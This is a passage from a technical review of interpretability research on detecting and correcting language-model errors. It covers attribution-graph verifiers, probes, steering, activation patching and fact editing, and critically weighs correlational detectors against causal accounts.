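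The researchers tested CRV on three kinds of problem: Boolean expressions such as "(True and False) or True", arithmetic expressions with single-digit numbers, and GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. For the expressions, they kept a step only if a larger language model and a program agreed on whether it was right. For GSM8K, they relied on the larger model. They discarded everything after the first wrong step, because it is unclear whether a correct calculation with a wrong number should count as correct.

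| Task | Wrong steps | AUROC of CRV | Best other method | Linear probe | MLP probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 0.2% | 0.759 | 0.588 | 0.529 | 0.536 |
| Arithmetic expressions | 1.2% | 0.925 | 0.765 | 0.542 | 0.544 |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 0.702 | 0.626 | 0.559 | 0.560 |

Apart from CRV, the best method on Boolean expressions was the probability of the most likely token. On the other two tasks, it was a score computed from all the logits. CRV beat both by a wide margin on the expressions. The Boolean figure is the least precise because its test set contained only about 50 wrong steps.

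### Why the probes did so badly

The probes scored close to chance, but their input was poorly chosen. Zhao and colleagues averaged the activations over all the tokens in a step and picked the layer that worked best on a small validation set. For Boolean expressions and GSM8K, this was layer 0, which contains the token vectors before any attention module or MLP has processed them. An average of these vectors shows which tokens a step contains but not their order, so it would be the same for "3 − 5 = 2" and "5 − 3 = 2", although only the second is correct. The choice of layer may also have been unreliable because there were so few wrong steps to learn from.

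Probes can do much better when they read the right token. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* applied them to Gemma 2 2B at the equals sign, just before the model writes a result. Most of its error detectors were more than 90% accurate on a balanced set of three-digit additions. On addition steps within longer solutions, they were 80% to 90% accurate in the later layers. The task was easier than CRV's because every step was an addition and the detectors only had to assess the first digit of the result. Zhao and colleagues tried the last token of each step, which worked slightly worse than the average, but the model has already written its result by that point.

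On more varied problems, probes perform poorly even when they read every token. In *Attention-Graph Curvature for the Verification of Mathematical Reasoning*, Kim, Lutzeyer and Guo (2026) tested several detectors on solutions by models with up to eight billion parameters. Their score combines how often a detector flags nothing in a correct solution with how often the first step it flags in a faulty solution is the first wrong one. A linear probe scored 0.183, an MLP probe 0.299 and a small transformer that read every token of a step 0.293. Adding statistics about the attention weights between tokens raised the transformer's score to 0.347. A classifier that used only attention-based statistics also scored 0.347.

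These results support the idea that patterns of information flow help to detect errors. Kim and colleagues measured these patterns without transcoders, and the extra computation made a forward pass take 18% longer. CRV takes orders of magnitude more computation than probes, and Zhao and colleagues present it as a scientific instrument, not a practical way to check a model's work.

### Which statistics mattered

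Zhao and colleagues removed one group of statistics at a time and retrained the classifier on arithmetic. The AUROC fell from 0.925 to 0.883 without the node statistics, to 0.896 without the global statistics and to 0.909 without the topological ones. The shape of the graph therefore mattered least, although CRV is based on the idea that errors leave a structural fingerprint. Some of the node statistics, such as the average activation of the features, hardly require a graph. A classifier trained on the transcoders' activations alone would show how much the tracing adds.

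The classifier also transferred poorly between tasks.

| Tested on | Trained on Boolean | Trained on arithmetic | Trained on GSM8K | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.759 | 0.616 | 0.458 | 0.652 |
| Arithmetic | 0.696 | 0.925 | 0.551 | 0.905 |
| GSM8K | 0.444 | 0.570 | 0.702 | 0.706 |

A classifier trained on arithmetic expressions scored 0.570 on GSM8K, worse than the best method that needs no training, even though GSM8K problems also require arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues conclude that different kinds of reasoning fail in different ways inside the model. But the classifier could also have learned accidental features of each task, such as the format of the working, which would transfer just as badly. Training on all three tasks restored most of the performance, which fits both explanations.

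### One correct alarm in about 400

AUROC does not depend on how common errors are, but the usefulness of an alarm does. Suppose someone sets the threshold so that CRV catches 95% of wrong Boolean steps. At this threshold, it also flags 79.17% of the right ones. In 100,000 steps, about 200 are wrong, and CRV flags 190 of these. It also flags 79.17% of the 99,800 right steps, or about 79,000. The probability that a flagged step is wrong is therefore

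P(wrong | flag) = 190 / (190 + 79,012) = 0.0024

or about 1 in 417. Someone who checked steps at random would find a wrong one about once in every 500, so the alarm hardly helps.

| Task | Wrong steps overall | Right steps flagged | Flagged steps that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 1 in 500 | 79.2% | 1 in 417 |
| Arithmetic | 1 in 83 | 37.1% | 1 in 33 |
| GSM8K | 1 in 15 | 79.6% | 1 in 13 |

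With a higher threshold, CRV would miss more errors but raise fewer false alarms. Across all levels of recall (the share of errors caught), an average of about 29% of flags are correct for arithmetic, 14% for GSM8K and 1% for Boolean expressions. CRV could therefore produce a useful shortlist of suspicious steps for arithmetic if missing many errors were acceptable. For Boolean expressions, most flags would be false alarms at almost any threshold.

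### Two corrected calculations

Zhao and colleagues also tried to correct errors by changing individual features. In one example, Llama had to evaluate (7\*((5+9)+7)), which is 147. It correctly calculated 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied 14 by 7 before adding the other 7, and answered 105. CRV flagged the multiplication step. The classifier's most important inputs indicated an unusually high activation late in the network, which the researchers traced to a single feature in the last layer associated with multiplication. They ran the model again up to the mistake and set this feature to zero. The model then calculated 14 + 7 = 21 and 7 × 21 = 147.

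The other example required the opposite change. When evaluating (-(5+(4\*9))), the model correctly reached 41, but then subtracted it from −1 and answered −42. When the researchers made a multiplication feature more active, the model multiplied 41 by −1 and gave the right answer, −41.

These are the only two corrections in the paper, including its appendix. Zhao and colleagues do not report how many other errors they tried to correct, so the success rate is unknown. They also do not report the effect of changing a random feature by the same amount. If the model sampled its tokens, it might have avoided the mistake on a second run without any intervention. Zhao and colleagues describe the study as exploratory and the result as a proof of concept.

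The first correction is also limited as evidence because the multiplication feature is in the last layer's MLP. After that point, the residual stream is only converted into logits, so the feature can affect only the choice of the next token. Setting it to zero probably made the model less likely to write "Multiply", and addition was the only other operation left. Lowering the logit of "Multiply" directly might have worked just as well. Whatever made "Multiply" too likely at this step must have happened in an earlier layer or at an earlier token.

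A simple test would be to set the same feature to zero on ((7\*14)+7), where the multiplication should come first. If the model then tried to add first, that would mean the feature promotes multiplication whether or not it is appropriate, so someone would have to know the correct next step before deciding whether to turn the feature up or down.

### Do the detected patterns cause the errors?

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the patterns CRV detects are "causally implicated in errors". Their argument has three premises:

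1. Statistics of the graphs predict errors.
2. The graphs show how the model computed the faulty steps.
3. Changing a feature found through a graph corrects errors.

There is good evidence that the statistics predict errors, at least for this model and these tasks. But the evidence is correlational, even though each edge of a graph estimates a causal effect, because the classifier learns only which statistics go along with wrong steps. A common cause, such as the length of the expression, could affect both the graph and the chance of a mistake. Zhao and colleagues partly addressed this by testing expressions with 5, 7 and 10 operators separately. CRV kept its advantage at each level, so it was not merely detecting harder problems. Other common causes remain possible, such as a step's position in the working.

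It is less clear that the graphs show how the model made its mistakes. Each graph starts from the last token of a finished step, so it traces how the model predicts the next token. After "7 \* 14 = 98", the next token may be a line break, whereas the model selected multiplication several tokens earlier. CRV may therefore be detecting how the model processes a mistake it has already written. Building the graphs at the last token before each step instead lowered the AUROC on arithmetic from 0.925 to 0.860. Much of the signal is therefore present before the model writes the mistake, but even these graphs trace only the prediction of the step's first token.

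The graphs also describe an altered model, with transcoders in place of the MLPs, that may not compute its output in the same way as the original. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a small network whose true circuit is known. Cross-layer transcoders have features that can write to several later layers at once. Suppose the network computes u = 2x in one layer and y = 3u in the next. A feature in the first layer could write 6x directly into the output of the second. The output would be right, but the graph would show one step instead of two. Training that rewards using few features can encourage this shortcut. CRV's transcoders each cover a single layer, so they cannot fail in exactly this way. But in real language models, the two types of transcoder sometimes imply very different circuits for the same behaviour, so at least one must then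 be misleading. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their transcoders give only one of many possible sets of features and that attribution is an incomplete approximation of how information flows.

The fixed attention weights are especially limiting when tracing mistakes in the order of operations. If the model multiplied 14 by 7 because it attended to the wrong 7, the graph would include the effects of attending to that 7 but not the reason the model attended to it.

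Finally, the interventions changed individual features, but the classifier uses summaries such as the average activation or the number of edges. It has no information about what any feature means, which Zhao and colleagues list among its limitations. The researchers had to inspect the graph themselves to get from an unusual summary to a multiplication feature. Even if setting this feature to zero reliably corrected errors, that would show that the feature affects the model's choice of operation, not that the patterns the classifier learned cause errors in general.

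*How Do Linear Probes Emerge* (2026) provides a template for a better test. It traces a probe's score and the model's output separately, then ablates the nodes that contribute to only one of them. For a probe that detects whether a text involves reasoning, ablating the nodes that contributed only to the probe's score never changed the model's next token, while ablating those that contributed only to the output changed it in 92% of cases. This is an extreme example, because the probe's score was strongly negative on every test prompt, so the model may have barely represented the concept on those prompts.

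Researchers could test CRV's causal claim by taking several hundred flagged steps and ablating the features that raise the error score the most. They could count how many wrong steps this corrects and how many right steps it spoils, then repeat the test with random features of similar activation. The causal claim would be much stronger if the targeted ablations corrected many more errors than the random ones without causing new errors.

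### Follow-ups on code and retrieved documents

CodeCircuit applies the same method to computer code, treating each line as a step. Zheng Zhao, the first author of the CRV paper, also co-wrote CodeCircuit, so it is not an independent replication. He and his colleagues tested Gemma 2 2B on short programming tasks and used GPT-4o to label each line as right or wrong.

| Language | AUROC of CodeCircuit | Best other method | Trained on another language |
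|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.799 | 0.514 | 0.532 to 0.554 |
| Java | 0.681 | 0.575 | 0.587 to 0.622 |
| C++ | 0.722 | 0.591 | 0.571 to 0.593 |

Most of the advantage disappeared when He et al. trained the classifier on one language and tested it on another, although they describe the transfer between languages as robust. They did not compare CodeCircuit with a probe trained on activations.

The labels are another problem, because GPT-4o was told to count every line after the first violation of the task's requirements as wrong too. If the first violation in a ten-line program is on line 6, the line number alone perfectly separates the correct lines (1 to 5) from the incorrect ones (6 to 10). The classifier's inputs include the total number of active features, which tends to grow with the length of the text and so could reveal roughly how far into a program a line is. CodeCircuit's AUROC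 rose to nearly 0.92 in longer programs. He and colleagues attribute this to richer activations in longer programs, but position could also become more informative as programs get longer. A classifier that uses only the line number would show how much of the result depends on position.

He and colleagues also describe one corrected error in detail. The model wrote a binary search, which finds a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range to search. It wrote "high = mid" instead of "high = mid - 1", a bug that can make the program run forever. Setting one feature in the middle layers to zero corrected the line. Unlike the multiplication feature in CRV, this feature is early enough to influence later computation, so the example is more informative about the mechanism. He and colleagues mention other successful corrections but, like Zhao and colleagues, give no success rate or comparison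 with random features.

In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, a separate group (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that attribution graphs also differ between right and wrong answers when a model answers questions using retrieved documents. They studied Llama 3 8B Instruct on three sets of questions that require information from several passages. The graphs for right answers had longer paths and more connections, and their influence was spread more evenly over the tokens. A classifier trained on the graphs was 11.53% more accurate, on average, than asking the model whether its own answer was right. This supports the correlational part of CRV's argument on a new task, although this study also lacks a comparison with probes.

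Guo and colleagues then tested an intervention on 667 questions instead of one or two. Their graphs suggested that the model goes wrong when it relies on the documents before it has processed the question properly. In the lower layers, they therefore multiplied the attention weights between the question's tokens by 1.5 and halved those on the documents. In the higher layers, they strengthened the connection between the question and the answer. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, or about 34 more correct answers.

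This is better evidence than a few selected corrections because it counts any right answers that the intervention made wrong. But Guo and colleagues report no comparison with other changes to the attention weights, so reducing attention to the documents might help for some reason unrelated to their explanation. They also used the same 667 questions to find the pattern and test the intervention, so the improvement is more likely to be partly specific to those questions.

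Researchers can also look for the source of an error by changing the written working, without tracing the model's internal computation. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) removes one step at a time and measures how much the log-probability of each later step changes. Suppose the mistaken step "7 \* 14 = 98" has a log-probability of −1 with the full working, −3 without the line "5 + 9 = 14", and −1.2 without the introductory sentence about the order of operations. The importance of the calculation is then 2 and that of the introduction is 0.2, which would show that the mistake depends much more on the earlier result than on the stated rule. The method needs only about one forward pass for each part of the prompt and the working, so testing every step is practical. It does not identify the internal computation that led from the earlier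 result to the mistake.

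## Whether finding an error signal makes it possible to correct the error

A developer can use a detector to identify answers that are probably wrong. To correct an answer by intervening on the network, the developer also needs to know which activation to change and what value to give it. An activation that predicts an error may not contribute to it, and changing one that does may still not produce the right answer.

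Suppose a model has to name the capital of Australia. Its logits are 5 for "Sydney", 4 for "Melbourne" and 3 for "Canberra", so it answers "Sydney". Three of its neurons relate to this error in different ways:

- P is active whenever a country's capital is not its largest city. The model often gets such questions wrong, so P predicts errors, but no later layer uses it. Setting P to 0 changes nothing.
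- S adds 2 to the logit of "Sydney". Setting S to 0 lowers this logit to 3, so S contributed to the error, but the model then answers "Melbourne".
- R is 0 on this question, and each unit of its activation adds 1 to the logit of "Canberra". Setting R to 3 corrects the answer, although R did nothing to promote "Sydney".

Setting R to 3 might also make the model answer "Canberra" to a question about France, so the developer has to know the right answer before choosing this repair. Detecting an error takes only one bit of information, right or wrong, whereas picking the right answer from 1,000 equally likely candidates takes about ten. Making the same change for every question cannot supply those bits, so it helps only if the model has already worked out the right answer or if the same response is always right.

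### Steering along the direction that detects hallucinations

The simplest attempt at a general repair is to steer with the detector's own direction. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tried this on seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. The models answered 500 trivia questions, and linear probes on the residual stream predicted which answers were wrong. The researchers then took the difference v between the average activations for right and wrong answers, within the reduced space the probe used, and changed the residual stream h to

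h′ = h + αv

Steering was applied at the last token of the prompt, in the layer where the probe worked best, at six strengths (α) from −3 to 3 standard deviations. It corrected 0% of the wrong answers in every model, at every strength.

The probes were better than chance, but the probability that the model gave to its own answer was usually a better detector.

| Model | Questions answered correctly | AUROC of the probe | AUROC of output confidence |
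|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 13.2% | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 9.6% | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 21.0% | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 33.3% | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL | 29.3% | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 43.8% | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.1% | 0.671 | 0.752 |

Output confidence scored higher than the probes in the five larger models, by up to 0.101. The paper's abstract gives the largest gap as 0.157, which does not match these scores. A probe can flag a likely error before the model writes anything, which output confidence cannot do, but probes that used only the prompt reached an AUROC of at most 0.663.

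One of two possible reasons Roy and colleagues give for the failed corrections is that the direction correlates with hallucinations but does not cause them. A small push of size α along the direction v changes the gap between the right answer's logit and the wrong one's by roughly α(g·v), where g is the gradient of that gap. If v is perpendicular to g, the push has almost no effect on the gap, however well v detects errors.

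The intervention may also have failed because it was too weak. It changed one layer at one position, so later layers could have used copies of the same information elsewhere. Steering the final layer instead corrected no errors either, but the researchers did not try steering several layers or positions together.

The models may also have lacked the facts needed to answer. GPT-2 small answered 13.2% of the questions correctly, and pushing it towards true answers in general could not supply facts it had not learned.

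It is also odd that the correction rate stayed at 0% when the models sampled their tokens at random, because a model that samples should get some questions right on a second attempt by luck, even without steering. The steering may have damaged the outputs, or the experiment may have a fault. Roy and colleagues do not report how often steering changed an answer or how many right answers it made wrong, which would help distinguish these explanations.

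### Steering that made answers more truthful

An older experiment was much more successful. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. They fitted a probe to each of the 1,024 attention heads in LLaMA-7B and chose the 48 heads whose probes were most accurate. At every token of the answer, they pushed each chosen head's output towards its average for true answers, by 15 standard deviations in the main setting.

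Each model's score was the share of its answers that were truthful multiplied by the share that were informative, so a model could not score well by always replying "I have no comment". In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, steering raised this score from 32.5% to 65.1%.

The choice of direction mattered a great deal. Li and colleagues compared several on LLaMA-7B, each at its best strength:

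| Direction of the push | Truthful × informative |
|---|---|
| No push | 30.5% |
| Random | 31.2% |
| The probe's weights | 34.8% |
| Average for true answers minus average for false ones | 42.3% |

Pushing along the probe's weights brought only about a third of the gain from the difference of averages.

Li and colleagues intervened in many more places than Roy and colleagues, and more strongly, which supports the idea that Roy and colleagues' intervention was too weak. But the tasks also differed. A question about a misconception has several acceptable answers, and the model may have learned both the myth and the correction. When Li and colleagues applied the same vectors to TriviaQA, the source of Roy and colleagues' questions, accuracy rose only from 89.6% to 91.1%, even though the model only had to rate the right answer above one plausible false answer. Steering also did worse on TruthfulQA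 than including example answers in the prompt, reaching 43.5% compared with 49.5% when both methods used the same small set of training questions.

*HACK* (2025) provides more direct evidence that how well steering works depends on whether the model has the relevant knowledge. It separates hallucinations on questions where the model has that knowledge from those where it does not, and steers 48 heads in each case. Steering improved accuracy substantially when the model had the knowledge and much less when it did not.

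A model that doesn't know the facts can still avoid some errors by refusing to answer. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2 2B about things that do not exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia". Probes distinguished these questions from questions about real things with an AUROC of 1.000. But shifting the model's activations along the difference between the average activations for nonexistent and real things made it refuse less often and make up more answers.

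The researchers then built directions from the vectors that the network uses to compute each word's logit. Their refusal direction raises the logits of words such as "cannot", and their detection direction raises those of cautious openings such as "Unfortunately". The cosine between the two directions was 0.12, so a push of length 1 along the detection direction moves the activations by only 0.12 along the refusal direction. Turning the detection direction 15° towards the refusal direction raises this to about 0.37.

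With the rotated direction, the model refused 60% of questions about plausible but made-up things, such as the "Treaty of Valmora", up from 13%. It wrongly refused one of 55 questions about real things. This is a real improvement, but the rotation may not be responsible for it. Galeone and colleagues did not try the unrotated direction on these questions, and in a smaller trial the model refused 85% of questions with the unrotated direction and 90% with the rotated one.

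In the same model, one direction could both detect and control the format of an answer. Gemma normally puts code markers around JSON, a common data format. Pushing the model towards an opening brace and away from the marker removed the markers every time, while none of 100 random directions had any effect. This repair is unusually easy because the first character should be the same in every answer, so one fixed push can supply it.

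### Counting the right answers that steering spoils

An intervention that corrects some answers may make others wrong. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, counted both effects in a task of recognising patients who need urgent help. Qwen 2.5 7B missed 79 of the 144 hazards among 400 cases, although a linear probe on its activations separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. Steerling-8B, a model designed to compute its output through thousands of named concepts, missed 85 of the 132 hazards used to test it.

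| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Recognised hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen: raising 20 sparse features linked to hazards | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: steering, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen: random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |
| Qwen: steering, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Steerling: setting hazard concepts to 0 | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
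| Steerling: setting random concepts to 0 | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |

The steering vector pointed from the average activation for missed hazards to the average for recognised ones. At low strength it did no better than a random direction, but at high strength it corrected 24% of the misses and lost few correct detections. In Steerling, the hazard concepts produced 17 corrections and the random concepts used as a control produced 26, so the 17 corrections are not evidence that hazard concepts in particular correct errors.

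Even the best result is hard to interpret. The comparison leaves out the 256 harmless cases, so a steering vector that made the model call every patient urgent would look perfect. Basu and colleagues also computed their steering vector from the same hazards they tested it on.

The gap between what the model represents and what its replies express may also be smaller than it appears. A doctor wrote 132 of the 144 hazards for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages from patients. A detector that recognised only who wrote the text would therefore have an AUROC of about 0.83. When Basu and colleagues improved the program that reads the model's replies, the measured share of hazards Qwen recognised rose from 45% to 73%.

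*Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test on medical exam and research questions, using probes fitted to the neurons of one layer in three medical models and Llama 3.1 8B. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.767 to 0.863, higher than that of the probability the model gave its own tokens. Probes on 500 randomly chosen neurons scored almost the same, so the signal was spread widely over the layer.

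The researchers then steered the neurons most associated with hallucination, and also steered along directions that separated right from wrong answers. This did not beat the controls by a significant margin in any of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. Changing the selected neurons shifted the outputs by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.008 for random neurons, a difference that could be due to chance. Stronger steering did not make the answers more or less correct, which is evidence against the steering having been too weak, at least for interventions in one layer. Some of the tests included fewer than 50 hallucinations, so they could have missed a real effect.

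Some of these probes may have detected the type of question instead of the error. Meditron-7B gave wrong answers to 74% of the questions in one dataset and 5% in another. For this model, a detector given only which of the four datasets each question came from would have an AUROC of about 0.77, compared with 0.796 for the probe. Within the two exam datasets, Meditron's probes scored only 0.612 and 0.582. If the probe's direction reflects question type, steering along it would probably not correct errors. Llama is the better test because its probes scored between 0.785 and 0.974 within each dataset, and steering did not work there either.

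### Breaking right answers and repairing wrong ones

Steering applies the same vector to every question. Activation patching can be more specific, because the researcher can copy an activation from a run in which the model answered the same question correctly.

In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) sampled 20 completions from Qwen2.5-1.5B for each of 61 prompts. For 27 prompts, the model produced at least two right and two wrong completions. When asked for the capital of Myanmar, for example, it sometimes wrote "Naypyidaw" and sometimes "Yangon", the former capital. Akarlar copied the residual stream at a single layer from a right run into a wrong one, or the other way round, just after the first generated token.

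A patch from a wrong run made a right answer wrong in 87.5% of trials, while a patch from a right run corrected a wrong answer in only 33.3%, each measured at the layer where it worked best. When the model tried again without a patch, it was right in 10.4% of trials. Akarlar concludes that hallucination is like a valley that a model falls into easily and has difficulty leaving.

The evidence that patching repairs answers is weak. Each layer had only 24 trials, three for each of eight prompts. The best of the 28 layers repaired eight answers (33.3%), while the average over all layers was 16.0%. If the true rate were 16% in every layer and the layers were independent, there would be a 55% chance of at least one layer reaching eight repairs. The comparison with the 10.4% baseline has a p-value of 0.025, but a Bonferroni correction for the 28 layers raises it to 0.7. Akarlar acknowledges that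 the results for the best layers are exploratory.

The measured rates are noisy. For the same patch at layer 20, the paper reports repair rates of 12.5%, 20.8%, 29.2% and 33.3% in different parts of the study, and spoiled-answer rates of 87.5% and 58.3%. Akarlar found that patching four tokens in a row repaired 33.3% of answers, compared with 12.5% for one token, and infers that a repair needs sustained intervention. But the single-token repair rate varied by as much between experiments.

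The bigger problem is that the 87.5% rate of spoiled answers has no control. Akarlar patched activations from unrelated prompts and from other wrong runs into wrong runs, but ran no such tests on right runs. The paper compares the 87.5% with the 10.4% of unpatched attempts that were right, but the relevant comparison is with the share that were wrong. That share was 55% across all 27 prompts, and probably higher for the eight prompts in the patching test, since the model was so rarely right on those. A suitable control would copy an activation from one right run into another and count how often the answer goes wrong. Without it, we do not know how much of the damage came from the wrong run's information.

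Even a patch that carried no information about the truth would spoil right answers more easily than it repaired wrong ones. Suppose a patch makes the model pick at random from ten cities, only one of which is right. It will spoil 90% of right answers and repair 10% of wrong ones. The asymmetry therefore doesn't require a special mechanism that makes errors hard to correct. For the same reason, an experiment that makes a model fail provides little evidence about how to make it succeed.

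Gemma 3 27B shows a similar difference between detecting an error and producing the right answer. Its self-checking signal predicted the model's verdict on an answer much better than it predicted whether the model would succeed in correcting that answer.

### Causal tracing and the editing of facts

Some researchers try to correct a wrong fact permanently by changing the model's parameters. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where a model recalls a fact, using a form of activation patching they call causal tracing. In a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", they added noise to the vectors of "Space Needle", then restored one clean activation at a time to see which made the model predict "Seattle" again.

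In GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. Restoring the layer 15 residual stream at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name.

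They tested this with an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). An MLP ends by multiplying its vector of neurons k by a matrix W. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME finds an output v that leads to "Paris" and changes W so that the vector k for "Space Needle" produces v. Leaving out an adjustment that protects other facts, the new matrix is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

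Multiplying by k gives W′k = Wk + (v − Wk) = v, as intended. The output for any vector perpendicular to k stays the same. On a standard test, 99.8% of the edits produced the new answer, which seemed to confirm that causal tracing had found the right place.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether edits work better in the layers that tracing picks out. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, and edited each fact in several layers. They measured success as

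rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new answer. An edit that raises it from 0.2 to 0.6 scores 0.5. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in this score, and the tracing effect explained 1.6%. Adding the tracing effect to the choice of layer raised the total only to 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME usually edits this model, facts with a larger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit.

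One reason tracing predicts little about where ROME succeeds is that ROME's average score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, which left few differences to predict. But tracing also predicted little for other editing methods, explaining at most another 3.2% of the variation. The relationship was clearest when the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise on the subject, which is almost the same task as tracing.

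Hase and colleagues think causal tracing can correctly show where the model carries information about a fact during a run, but that this is a different question from where to edit the model. An edit in another layer can override that information by adding something stronger to the residual stream, just as neuron R can outweigh neuron S without having caused the error.

Later studies give mixed results:

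- *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the location of the Eiffel Tower to layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. Tracing may therefore be too imprecise to pick a single layer.
- *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that fill in hidden tokens instead of writing from left to right. Tracing closely matched the best layers for editing in one, LLaDA (a correlation of 0.98), but not in the other, Dream (0.33).
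- *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) edited Gemma 3 and got slightly better results in traced layers than in the last three, with 95.2% of edits succeeding against 94.8%. The last three layers are a weak alternative, though, and the study does not include a comparison with random layers.

Tracing can therefore be a useful guide to editing in some models, but researchers have to test the edits to find out which models those are. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) also reports that edits succeed much less often under conditions closer to real use. Editing still requires someone to know the right answer and supply it, because ROME can insert "Paris" as easily as "Seattle", whichever is correct.

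### Repairs at randomly chosen heads

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, used Li and colleagues' method to test whether a successful edit shows that the edited part of the network was responsible for the error. They chose the 16 heads in Alpaca-7B whose probes best separated true from false answers, and steered them with the difference of averages. This worked much better than steering 16 random heads in the same way, which suggests that the chosen heads have a special role in truthfulness.

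However, the difference of averages may be a poor vector for the random heads. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the intervention at each set of heads to make true answers more likely and false ones less likely. The trained intervention worked about as well at the chosen heads as it did across all the heads, but it often worked about as well at random heads too.

Wang and Veitch tested 24 randomly picked heads one at a time. Five of them each gave results as good as the full training, though none of the five had a very accurate probe. The chosen heads did keep a small advantage when the model only had to rank given answers instead of writing its own. Training can evidently make many heads usable for correcting the output, including heads that showed little sign beforehand of distinguishing true answers from false ones. Similarly, correcting the multiplication step in Llama by repairing one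 feature does not show that the mistake began there.

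## When a correlational detector is enough and when a causal account is needed

Deciding which answers to double-check doesn't require knowing where in the network a mistake began, but guaranteeing that the mistake will never happen again probably does. Researchers disagree about whether a correlation is enough for the many tasks in between.

### The argument for causal accounts

1. Researchers test a detector on one range of inputs.
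2. An association between an activation and an error can break when the inputs change.
3. Mechanisms are more stable than associations.

Therefore, outside the tested range, researchers can rely only on causal findings.

There is plenty of evidence that correlations can fail on new kinds of input. For example, the classifier that Zhao and colleagues trained on graphs of arithmetic steps did badly on word problems. If a probe reads information that the model doesn't use, a possibility that Arora raises in *The Hittite problem* (2023), the correlation between the activation and the output may not hold on new inputs.

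The claim that mechanisms are more stable is harder to assess. It is true in one sense, because a network uses the same parameters for every input, but the effect of an intervention can still vary. For example, if one step computes y = max(0, a − 1), raising a from 0 to 1 leaves y at 0, while raising it from 1 to 2 adds 1 to y.

Researchers also average these effects over prompts they have chosen. If the prompts are of several types z, then

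average effect = Σ p(z) × (effect on prompts of type z)

where p(z) is the share of prompts of that type. Suppose an ablation lowers accuracy by 40 points on statements and by 0 on questions. With 90% statements, the average effect is 36 points, but with 10% statements it is only 4. A researcher who has measured each type separately can recalculate the average for a new mix, but can't calculate the effect on a type of prompt that nobody has tested. Joshi and colleagues call the problem of when an effect carries over transportability. They list it as an open question whether anyone can predict, before editing a model, which prompts the edit will generalise to.

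Circuits have the same weakness. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that rephrasing a task's prompts tends to activate a different circuit. A new batch of prompts from the same source can also lead researchers to a different circuit, although a better search method reduces this problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) points out that researchers seldom report how uncertain a circuit is.

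Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence that causal findings carry over to unfamiliar inputs, in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They tried to predict whether a model's answers would be right on unfamiliar versions of five tasks. One task is to determine whether an item's price lies between two bounds, and an unfamiliar version might replace the dollar sign with a lira sign. Earlier work had found activations that represent whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper one.

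For each new question, the researchers copied these activations into runs on familiar questions and checked whether the model then repeated its answer to the new question. If it did so consistently, the answer probably came from the two comparisons and was likely to be right. This method improved the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods, which used output confidence or probes chosen without causal evidence. On familiar inputs, methods based on causal features did about as well as output confidence or slightly better.

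This supports the third premise for tasks whose mechanism researchers already know, at least in part. It doesn't show that every causal finding carries over. Huang and colleagues chose which activations to use based on the causal experiments, but the method is still a detector, because its score only correlates with correctness.

### Predicting a rule from attention patterns

Even if mechanisms are usually more stable, some associations may be stable enough to rely on. Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, found one in small transformers that classified strings of brackets. The training strings fitted two rules:

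- **Equal count:** the string has as many closing brackets as opening ones.
- **Nesting:** the string has equal counts, and at no point have more brackets closed than opened.

The string "(())" satisfies both rules and "(()" satisfies neither, so a model could learn either rule and make no mistakes on such strings. The string "())(" distinguishes the rules because it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but closes a bracket that was never opened. The models did not see strings like this in training.

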